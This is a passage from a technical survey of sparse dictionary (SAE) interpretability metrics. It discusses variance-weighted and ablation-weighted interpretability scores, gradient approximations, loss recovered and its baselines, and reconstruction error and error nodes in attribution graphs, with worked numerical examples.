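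When one direction has nearly all the variance, the interpretable share depends mostly on which latents reconstruct that direction, however the variance is divided. In GPT-2, the dominant direction has 97% of the variance at the layer Delisle and Tan used. If interpretable latents account for 90% of the remaining 3%, their share of the total could be anywhere from 2.7% to 99.7%, depending on how much of the dominant direction they reconstruct.

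The limited evidence suggests that these latents are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues could not immediately interpret the opposite pairs that rebuild the top direction in Gemma 2 2B. Delisle and Tan had one language model explain the 100 latents with the largest effect on loss in a Pythia-1.4B dictionary, and a second model test the explanations. The explanations scored 0.551 on average, where 0.5 is chance. When they trained a dictionary with the dominant direction removed from its input, the corresponding score was 0.732. Scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two other Pythia models, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. At most 2.6% of tiles reappeared when training started from another random seed. In an affected model, a variance-weighted score would therefore depend mostly on latents that another training run would replace.

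Preparing the activations differently can reduce the problem. Leaving out the first token lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Gao and colleagues scale every token's activation to the same length, which stops the largest ones from dominating. In the original units, one of their GPT-2 dictionaries fails to explain a share of the variance outside the dominant direction that is 10.9 times its unexplained share overall. After scaling, the ratio is only 1.03. Another option is to remove the dominant direction before calculating the weights and report it separately. A variance-weighted score means little unless its author reports which of these steps they took.

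### Large directions with little effect on predictions

Even without massive activations, variance is an imperfect guide to what the model uses. Squared error treats every direction alike, whereas later layers respond to some directions much more than others. For small changes, replacing the activation's component along a direction with its mean changes the predictions by a KL divergence of roughly

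$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction and $h$ is how sensitive the output is to it. A direction with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.0002 has an effect of 0.01. One with variance 1 and sensitivity 0.2 has an effect of 0.1, ten times as much from a hundredth of the variance. Nullspace latents are an extreme case, because they write in directions that barely affect the logits except through normalisation.

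In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that the direction of greatest variance just before layer 10 of GPT-2 small is almost exactly the direction of the outlier activation at the first token. Replacing the activation's component along this direction with the value from another text, at every position after the first, barely changed the model's output. The KL divergence was 0.01, the smallest for any of the 30 directions of greatest variance. A standard dictionary still had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's outputs had only two latents in the same cluster.

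The direction does matter at the first token. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2's first-token activations are more than ten times as long as the others and unusually easy to reconstruct relative to their size, yet replacing them with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. Braun and colleagues' output-trained dictionary preserved the direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction) but poorly elsewhere (0.262), a difference that can't be seen in a single variance figure for the direction.

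Braun and colleagues' end-to-end dictionary learning replaces the reconstruction term in the training loss with the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions with the dictionary inserted. The language model's weights stay fixed. The dictionary could match the original predictions through computations in later layers that the original model does not use, so a second version also penalises differences in those layers' activations. The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

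| Training aim | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard dictionary used about twice as many active latents as the third dictionary and still raised the loss slightly more. At the same L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard one did. Enlarging the standard dictionary or training it for longer made no noticeable difference.

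The end-to-end dictionaries' reconstructions were much worse than the standard dictionary's. At positions after the first token, the output-only dictionary's reconstructions averaged 31% of the length of the original activations, compared with 92% for the standard dictionary. Part of this gap is harmless because later layers normalise their input, so a shorter vector can have the same effect. Rescaling the vectors before comparing them greatly improved the end-to-end dictionaries' variance explained but left the overall pattern similar.

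These dictionaries do not seem to be less interpretable than standard ones. Braun and colleagues scored the interpretability of about 200 random latents from each of several dictionaries. At similar L0, latents from the dictionaries that also match later layers had about the same average score as those from the standard ones. At a similar rise in loss, they scored higher in layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference in layer 10.

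This is good evidence that some latents in standard dictionaries explain variance that the model barely uses. The output-only version is weaker evidence about what the model does use, because it learned quite different latents from different random seeds and produced activations in later layers that were far from the original ones. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) also found that fully end-to-end dictionaries did worse on several tests of whether latents separate concepts, despite similar prediction loss. Karvonen suggests this could be because training on whole passages prevents shuffling of the activations.

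Karvonen fine-tuned standard dictionaries on both reconstruction and KL divergence for only the last 25 million training tokens, which removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss the dictionaries had caused. An update restricted to rank 2 achieved more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Much of the harm from imperfect reconstruction therefore seems to come from a simple error that ordinary squared-error training does not prioritise.

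### Interpretability and variance in published results

No published study appears to report a variance-weighted interpretability score for a whole dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, in which one model writes an English description of an activation and another reconstructs the activation from it. The description comes before the reconstruction, whereas dictionary latents are usually described afterwards. Variance explained is therefore a measure of the description of a whole activation rather than of individual dictionary latents.

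Munigety's study comes closest to measuring how much variance interpretable latents explain. It used template sentences that mention two people, and GPT-2 small had to predict which one receives an object. Munigety identified 15 latents that respond to particular names in the receiving role. These latents alone explained 30.7% of the variance, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary. They make up only 1.5% of the latents, so they get far more weight by variance than by count. Munigety did not try to interpret the other latents, so 30.7% can't be taken as the share explained by all the interpretable ones. The model was still correct on 98% of prompts with all 15 removed, so latents can explain much of the variance without the model depending on them.

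There is indirect evidence that latents that explain more variance tend to be easier to interpret. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 from different random seeds. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Stable latents had higher detection scores than unstable ones, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. Unstable latents more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments.

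Gerasimov and colleagues then removed groups of latents and measured how much the variance explained fell. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. On those averages, the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often as the stable group. Removing the stable group still reduced variance explained much more than removing the unstable group, which reduced it only slightly.

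If the same relationship held across the whole dictionary, weighting by variance would raise the average score, whereas weighting by firing frequency usually lowers it. But the study compares two groups and does not test whether scores rise with variance within either group. It also provides little evidence about the few latents with the most variance, which Delisle and Tan's results suggest could be exceptions.

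To estimate the average score weighted by own energy directly, researchers could sample firings as they could for the frequency-weighted score, but with probability proportional to $f_i^2\|d_i\|^2$. They would then score the latent in each sampled firing and take the mean.

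## Weighting latents by their effect on the model's output

A latent can explain much of the variance at one layer but have little effect on later layers. Researchers therefore weight each latent by how much the model's output changes when they ablate it.

### Change in loss and change in the predictions

Let $L(x)$ be the model's average loss on a passage when the activations at the dictionary's layer are $x$. Ablating latent $i$ subtracts its contribution, $f_i(x_t)\,d_i$, from the activation at every token $t$. Write $x^{(-i)}$ for the result, and $P$ and $P^{(-i)}$ for the model's next-token predictions before and after. There are then two natural weights:

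$$w_i^{\mathrm{loss}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x^{(-i)})-L(x)\big]\qquad\qquad w_i^{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(-i)}\big)\big]$$

The ablation removes only this latent's contribution, so the reconstruction error and any influence it has remain. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) both ablate latents this way. The latent can also be set to its mean instead of zero. The choice hardly matters for a rare latent, whose mean is close to zero. But for a latent that fires on 90% of tokens, zero is an unusual value, and part of the damage from zeroing it may come from removing a constant that later layers depend on.

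The two weights can differ for the same latent. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 90% and token B 10%, and ablating one latent changes both to 50%. Ablation then raises the loss by 0.59 nats if A comes next and lowers it by 1.61 nats if B does. If A comes next 90% of the time, the average loss rises by 0.37 nats. This equals the KL divergence, as it always does when the text follows the model's own probabilities. If A came next only half the time, ablation would lower the average loss by 0.51 nats, while the KL divergence would still be 0.37. The latent affects the model's output equally in both cases, but in the second it makes the predictions worse.

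### The gradient estimate

Exact ablation requires a separate run of the model for every latent. A passage of 256 tokens with an L0 of 50 has 12,800 firings, and measuring the effect of each one separately takes 12,800 runs. A first-order estimate replaces these runs with a gradient. For a small change in the activation, the loss changes by the change times the gradient, so removing latent $i$ on a token raises the loss by about

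$$-f_i\,d_i\cdot\nabla_x L$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every token. Estimating each latent's effect then takes only a dot product between the gradient and the latent's decoder direction. Marks and colleagues also use a version for paired texts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". It estimates the effect of replacing a latent's value on one text with its value on the other, and takes one more forward pass.

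A latent's activation and gradient have to be multiplied at each token before averaging over tokens. If a latent fires mostly where the output is sensitive to it, multiplying its mean activation by the mean gradient would understate its effect. Guo and colleagues give the ablation of a rarely firing latent as an example of this problem.

The estimate also assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to zero. The example with tokens A and B shows what happens when it doesn't.

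| Next token | Probability | Exact rise in loss (nats) | First-order estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| B | 10% | −1.61 | −1.98 |
| **Average** | | **0.37** | **0.00** |

When A comes next, the estimate is too low because the model already gives A a high probability, so a small change hardly affects the loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that the estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero, because the score is then small however much the activation matters.

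Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the original activation and the ablated one. With ten points, the estimate for A is 0.63, close to the exact value of 0.59. Marks and colleagues compared both methods with exact ablation in Pythia-70M. The first-order estimate was generally good but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, but they require more computation as the number of points and the depth of the model increase.

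The zero in the last row of the table is a separate problem. Probabilities add up to 1, so making some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and to first order the effects on the loss cancel on average if the text follows the model's own predictions. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, but the remaining average reflects that mismatch more than the latent's importance. The estimate also fails for KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed and so has zero gradient there. A gradient weight for general text therefore requires taking absolute values on each token before averaging, or using integrated gradients. Studies of single tasks usually avoid the problem by measuring something else, such as the difference in log-probability between two chosen answers.

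On such measures, the first-order estimate does fairly well. Guo and colleagues tested it on eleven tasks with dictionaries for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using the log-probability of the right answer. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the estimate correctly predicted whether the log-probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to how the latent's activation and the output vary together across prompts was right in only 17% to 35%. Predicting the direction is a weak test of a weight, because the weight must also be the right size.

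The estimated size of an effect can also depend on the gradient method used. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which changes the rules of the backward pass. The two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

### Signed effects, single tasks and indirect paths

Like negative projection shares, signed effects can push a weighted score above 100%. If an interpretable latent improves the loss by 3 units and an uninterpretable one worsens it by 2, the score is 3/(3 − 2), or 300%. With absolute values, it is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Absolute values are better for measuring influence, but signed values are needed to tell whether that influence helps.

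It also matters whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging. A latent that raises the right answer's log-probability in half the examples and lowers it by the same amount in the other half has an average signed effect of zero. Marks and colleagues average over examples and then keep latents whose average effect is large in absolute value, so they would drop this latent.

The choice of text affects these weights even more than it affects weights based on firing frequency. Suppose one latent fires on one token in 10,000 in general text and ablating it raises the loss by 2 nats per firing, while another fires on 30% of tokens and ablating it raises the loss by 0.01 nats per firing. The frequent latent then has 15 times the weight of the rare one on general text, but the rare latent has 200 times the weight of the frequent one on a task where both fire at the answer in every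 example.

Even within a task, the influential latents differ from example to example. Li and Subramani used Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope dictionary at each of its 26 layers. For each example, they took the latents with nonzero estimated effects and listed the 10% with the highest estimates. Latents that appeared on at least half of a task's lists made up only 17% of the average list, ranging from 2% to 41% across six tasks. This share averaged 9% for neurons and was above 90% on every task for whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

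The shared latents depended on the task. Ablating a task's own shared latents reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's, and the difference averaged 28% of the original accuracy. A weight measured on arithmetic is therefore a poor estimate of a latent's effect on a multiple-choice task, and an average over a whole task may describe few of its examples well.

Ordinary ablation measures a latent's direct and indirect effects on the output together. The direct effect travels along the residual stream to the unembedding matrix without passing through any later layer, and changes the logits by roughly $f_i W_U d_i$, divided by the scale of the final normalisation. The indirect effect passes through later attention layers and MLP blocks.

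A latent can have a large effect on the answer without affecting it directly. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Marks and colleagues found latents that detect the subject's number at the subject itself, and others that help carry this information to the end of the clause. The direct path from "athlete" affects only the prediction of the word right after it, so the latents that detect number there can influence the verb only through later layers. Marks and colleagues call the full effect of ablating a latent its "indirect effect", which in causal mediation analysis means all of the input's effect that passes through the latent.

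### Two redundant latents

Ablation effects do not add up when latents interact. Suppose two latents each have an activation of 1 when they fire, and the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B is

$$4\min(1,\;f_1+f_2)-2$$

Either latent is then enough to produce answer A. The table compares this with a model that needs both latents, where the difference is $4\max(0,\;f_1+f_2-1)-2$.

| Latents removed | Either is enough | Both are needed |
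|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (answer A) | 2 (answer A) |
| First only | 2 (answer A) | −2 (answer B) |
| Second only | 2 (answer A) | −2 (answer B) |
| Both | −2 (answer B) | −2 (answer B) |

If A is correct, a fall from 2 to −2 raises the loss by exactly 2 nats. Removing both latents therefore raises the loss by 2 nats in either model. The two separate ablation effects add up to 0 when either latent is enough and to 4 when both are needed. The gradient estimate is also 0 for the redundant pair, because small changes to either activation have no effect.

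This can drastically change a weighted score. Suppose the two redundant latents are interpretable, and removing a third, uninterpretable latent raises the loss by 0.1 nats whether or not the other two are present. Ablating latents one at a time gives the third latent all the weight, so the interpretable share is 0%. Removing the interpretable pair together raises the loss by 2 nats, out of 2.1 for all three latents, so the share becomes 95%.

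One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a latent's effect over every possible order of removal. In both models above, removing a latent raises the loss by 2 nats in one order and by nothing in the other, so each latent gets 1 nat and the values add up to the correct total. With 50 active latents there are about $3\times10^{64}$ orders, so a researcher can only sample them. Keeping only the well-explained latents avoids dividing the effect among individual latents.

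Real models seem to have some redundancy. Munigety removed 15 latents for names from GPT-2 small, with little effect. Li and Subramani found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, also on sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. Ablating the 256 latents shared by at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of latents lowered the right name's log-probability by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template and that the latents that select the name vary between examples. But the second ablation also removed many more latents, about 1,000 to 3,000 per example, so the first may have left accuracy unchanged partly because backup latents compensated.

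### Ratings of the most influential latents

Marks and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether influential latents are interpretable. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of latents and reconstruction errors that together produce a behaviour. The tasks included subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in the athlete example, and telling professors from nurses by their biographies. They then had people rate, from 0 to 100, the interpretability of the 30 latents with the largest estimated effects on each task and of randomly sampled latents. They made the same comparison for neurons as a baseline.

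| Units rated | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Most influential, agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Most influential, biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Choosing latents by their effect raised the average rating by about 10 points on one task and 29 on the other, but made little difference for neurons. So in these tasks, weighting by effect would probably give a higher score than counting latents equally.

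The increase may differ in size on other tasks. Many of the influential latents in the biography task simply detected gendered pronouns and names, which are easy to recognise. The agreement latents may deserve higher ratings, because raters often looked for a shared topic and missed grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They saw both the text on which each latent fired and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, so their ratings partly reflect the latent's effect on the model's output, unlike most automated scores.

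The biography task also tested whether the interpretations were right. The classifier was trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession. Its circuit contained 67 latents, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its accuracy on gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating 55 latents chosen by their measured effect on gender accuracy, which requires data the person didn't have, also gave 88.5% on profession. The person's interpretations were therefore good enough to predict the effect of removing these latents.

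On general text, by contrast, explanations of the latents with the largest effect on loss in Delisle and Tan's Pythia-1.4B dictionary scored barely above chance. Weighting by effect may therefore give more weight to interpretable latents on a narrow task and to uninterpretable ones on general text. The studies also used different models and scoring methods, so the choice of text is only one possible reason for the difference.

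### Interpretability and steering

Steering changes the output by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares interpretability with steering for 90 dictionaries, covering three models, five designs and six levels of L0. It tries several steering strengths for each latent and uses the best one. A language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept in the latent's description, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

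Dictionaries with higher average interpretability tended to steer better, but the association was weak, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen dictionaries steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among dictionaries with an L0 of about 50, but slightly negative at about 520 and 820. Within groups of equal L0, it averaged 0.17, with a 95% interval that included zero. Some of the overall association may therefore come from sparser dictionaries doing better on both measures.

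The study then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. For most latents, this change was close to zero. Selecting those with large changes improved steering scores by 53% over the best previous selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. This correlation compares whole dictionaries, so we can't tell from it whether the influential latents within a dictionary are easier or harder to interpret than the rest.

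A steering score also differs from an ablation weight. Steering adds an artificially strong activation, often where the latent would have been inactive, while ablation removes an activation that was there. The judge checks the output for the concept named in the latent's description, so a latent whose effect is strong but doesn't match its description gets a low steering score.

### What makes a latent fire and what it does

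Most interpretability scores measure how well someone can predict when a latent fires, while an ablation weight measures how much the latent's firing changes the model's output. Weighting the scores by ablation effect gives the share of the total effect that comes from latents with predictable firing. People may be able to predict when those latents fire without understanding how they change the output.

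Following the model's computation requires knowing both when a latent fires and what it does when it fires. Suppose latents with predictable firing account for 60% of the total effect, and latents whose effect someone can describe account for 50%. Latents in both groups could account for anywhere from 10% to 50%.

A latent's activity can be closely associated with an answer but have little effect on it. Guo and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. They ranked 39 latents by how strongly each one's activity was statistically associated with the right answer across prompts. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common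 the problem is.

Their wider results suggest it is common. For the latents they selected by association, a probe's coefficient was typically tens to hundreds of times the effect the gradient predicted. On new prompts, ablating latents chosen by their estimated effect also had a larger average effect than ablating latents chosen by correlation or probe coefficients.

The mismatch arises because ordinary prompts move the activations only in certain directions, and an intervention may move them in others. Two models could behave identically on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to the intervention, so no statistic based only on those prompts can predict the response. In Guo and colleagues' data, the typical steering change lay almost entirely outside the directions in which the observed activations varied, partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and the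 activations from eleven prompts can vary in at most ten independent directions. More prompts would reveal more of the model's behaviour, but a gradient gives the missing information directly.

### Measuring and explaining effects

One way to describe a latent's effect is by how many output tokens it changes. Gao and colleagues ablated latents one at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every logit at that token and later ones, 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the resulting list of changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, their measure is

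$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\big(\sum_j|\delta_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j\delta_j^2}$$

If an ablation changes $m$ of the $n$ logits by equal amounts and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is $m/n$. For random changes drawn from a normal distribution, it is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. Ablating latents gave 10% to 14%, while ablating single coordinates of the residual stream gave 60%, nearly as diffuse as random changes.

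Latents therefore have much more concentrated effects than coordinates do, but their effects are still broad, since 10% to 14% of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary is about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position. The measure also doesn't depend on the size of the effect, since doubling every change leaves it the same, so it can't serve as a weight. It may still indicate which effects people could describe.

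A dictionary that does well on this measure may have latents whose firing is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues found that raising the number of active latents per token made the latents' effects more concentrated, until that number reached 512 in a model with 768 coordinates. The same increase made the latents' firing harder to explain with simple token patterns.

Paulo and colleagues use intervention scoring, which directly scores explanations of a latent's effect on the model's output. One latent near the end of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6, because it fires where such words are likely to come next, and those places are hard to describe from the preceding text.

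1. Take passages on which the latent fires, and cut each one off at the first firing.
2. On some of the passages, amplify the latent and show an explainer which next tokens become more likely. The explainer writes a short description, $z$, of what the latent promotes.
3. On the other passages, let the model write up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent amplified.
4. Have another language model estimate how probable the description is given each text.

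The score is the average increase in the description's log-probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z\mid\text{amplified text})-\ln p(z\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

If "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the amplified text and 0.5% after the normal text, the score for that pair is ln 4, or 1.39. Strong enough amplification could make any latent easy to describe, for example by forcing the model to repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the amplification so that every latent causes about the same KL divergence from the normal predictions.

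At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the scores were higher than for a randomly initialised dictionary or for descriptions shuffled among latents. They were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, and many latents that scored poorly on fuzzing had effects that were easy to describe. A dictionary's influential latents could therefore be more interpretable than activation-based scores suggest. But the correlation also means that latents whose firing is well explained don't tend to have well-explained effects, so the share understood in both respects could be small.

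Intervention scores were low in early layers, where a latent's influence passes through many steps before reaching the output. A low score there doesn't mean the latent has no clear role, since it may supply information to other latents. The scores also don't measure how much a latent normally matters, because weak latents are amplified until they change the predictions as much as strong ones. Estimating how much of the model's output comes from latents with understandable effects would still require weighting the intervention scores by ablation effects measured at the latents' natural activations.

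## The part of the model that the dictionary misses

Every weighted score so far is a share of the dictionary's total, so it leaves out the reconstruction error. A share of the model has to be divided by the model's total instead. Suppose interpretable latents account for 80% of a reconstruction that explains 75% of the variance. If the shares are additive, these latents account for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the variance, other latents account for 15%, and the dictionary misses the remaining 25%. Even if every latent were interpretable, the figure could not rise above 75%.

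One dictionary can score higher than another on the interpretable share of its reconstruction but lower on the interpretable share of the total variance. If interpretable latents account for 90% of a very sparse reconstruction that explains 60% of the variance, they account for 54% of the total. If they account for 75% of a denser reconstruction that explains 85%, they account for 64% of the total. Frequency-weighted scores can't be converted to a share of the total in this way, because the reconstruction error has no firings to count.

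The shares add up only if the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. If activations average zero and a dictionary shrinks each one to 90% of its true length, the error has a tenth of the activation's length and so a hundredth of its squared length. The dictionary then explains 99% of the variance, although a tenth of every activation is missing.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered applies the same idea to the model's predictions. Let $L$ be the model's normal loss, $L_{\mathrm{dict}}$ its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ its loss when zeros replace them. Then

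$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\mathrm{dict}}-L}{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-L}$$

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. Using the dictionary's reconstruction therefore increased the loss 21% as much as zeroing the layer did. A dictionary with 131,072 latents, 32 times as many, recovered 94.5%, which removed about three quarters of the remaining increase.

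Bricken and colleagues warn against reading much into these percentages. They expect a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last. The percentages also include every latent in the dictionary, not all of which they considered cleanly interpretable. They still believed that the 79% measured something real, because ablating individual latents, such as one for Arabic script, lowered the probabilities of the tokens they expected it to affect.

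The effects of separate latents on the loss aren't additive, so multiplying the 79% by an interpretable share, as in the variance example, would be wrong. A direct measurement would involve keeping only the interpretable latents, inserting their partial reconstruction into the model and computing the loss recovered.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In an invented example, the model's normal loss is 2.0 nats and the dictionary always raises it to 2.2.

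| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the residual stream | 12.0 | 98% |
| Set the residual stream to its mean | 7.0 | 96% |
| Zero one MLP block | 2.5 | 60% |

The dictionary does the same damage in every row. Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a reconstruction that explains its behaviour very poorly gets a high score. With the numbers in the top row, an unrelated, much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 nats would score 90%.

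The baseline doesn't affect the ranking of dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. But it makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare. The 79% for an MLP layer could easily reflect less damage to the model than a score in the high nineties for a residual stream.

### Training compute as a yardstick

Gao and colleagues suggest measuring how much training compute a comparable model would need to reach the same loss. When they inserted their dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, the loss was what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% against the zero baseline.

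The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose the loss of a well-trained model follows $L=aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. A model with the higher loss $L_{\mathrm{dict}}$ then needs only this fraction of the original compute:

$$\left(\frac{L}{L_{\mathrm{dict}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.24 nats lowers the compute fraction to about 10%, while the loss recovered is 97.6% against a zero baseline of 12 nats. The compute fraction also depends on the model's original loss. If that were 4.0 nats, the same 0.24-nat rise would lower the fraction to about 31%.

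This yardstick needs a reliable curve from a family of similar models, and the result is sensitive to that curve. With $\alpha=0.1$, the rise from 2.0 to 2.24 nats corresponds to 32% of the compute instead of 10%. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would still predict most ordinary text nearly as well, so 10% of the compute does not mean 10% of what the model has learned. The 10% is better read as a sign that one dictionary, at one layer, loses much of what the last 90% of training gained. This figure also includes the contribution of latents that nobody can interpret.

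### What the error contains

Wider dictionaries leave less error, but the error may never reach zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. One term shrinks as the number of latents grows. The other depends only on $k$, the number of latents active per token:

$$e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

If Gao and colleagues' fit holds far beyond the dictionaries they trained, an infinitely wide dictionary with $k=128$ active latents would still leave 18% of the variance unexplained. They had not been sure that such a floor should exist. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

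To study the missing part directly, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error in two. They fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation $x$:

$$x-\hat{x}=Bx+\nu$$

$Bx$ is the linear error, and the remainder $\nu$ is the nonlinear error. The error is split this way because a feature the dictionary hasn't learned yet should have its own direction in $x$. If such directions overlap little, a matrix can pick them out, so missing features should appear mostly in the linear error.

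Across many dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The cosine similarity between its prediction and the activation was only about 0.5. It would have been close to 1 if the matrix were just correcting reconstructions that were too short. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger and smaller dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens.

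The nonlinear error limits how much variance wider dictionaries can explain. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries got wider at the same L0. For example, if a dictionary misses 25% of the variance, with 12 points of linear error and 13 of nonlinear error, a much wider one might cut the linear error to 5 points and still miss 18%. The nonlinear error fell when L0 rose, and in some other layers it also fell somewhat with width, though few dictionaries were available there.

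Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added one part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared. Each part removed roughly as much as its size would predict, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The model therefore uses the nonlinear error too, so it should count against the dictionary in a measure of variance explained.

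It is less clear whether the nonlinear error consists of something other than missing features. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error, starting from errors of about equal size. The dictionary for the linear error explained 46% of its variance, and the one for the nonlinear error explained 41%. Latents from the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on a detection-style test. Both differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small, and the nonlinear error must contain a good deal of sparse structure for a dictionary to explain 41% of it.

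The encoder's choice of activations does not seem to be the main cause of the error. With the decoder directions fixed, a slower search for better activations reduced total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The outputs of dictionaries for earlier parts of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so someone tracing a computation through several layers could use them to recover only a little of the missing part.

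### Error nodes

Errors matter more when dictionaries replace many layers at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the resulting model's top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

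To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at every layer, which restores the original output exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, so that the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes in an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace it further back. Nobody can look up what makes it active either. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer* that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow through it starts at error nodes.

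Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids these nodes. Both start from the absolute strengths of the connections, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that travels along paths containing no error nodes.
- The **completeness score** takes the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, then averages these shares in proportion to each node's influence on the output.

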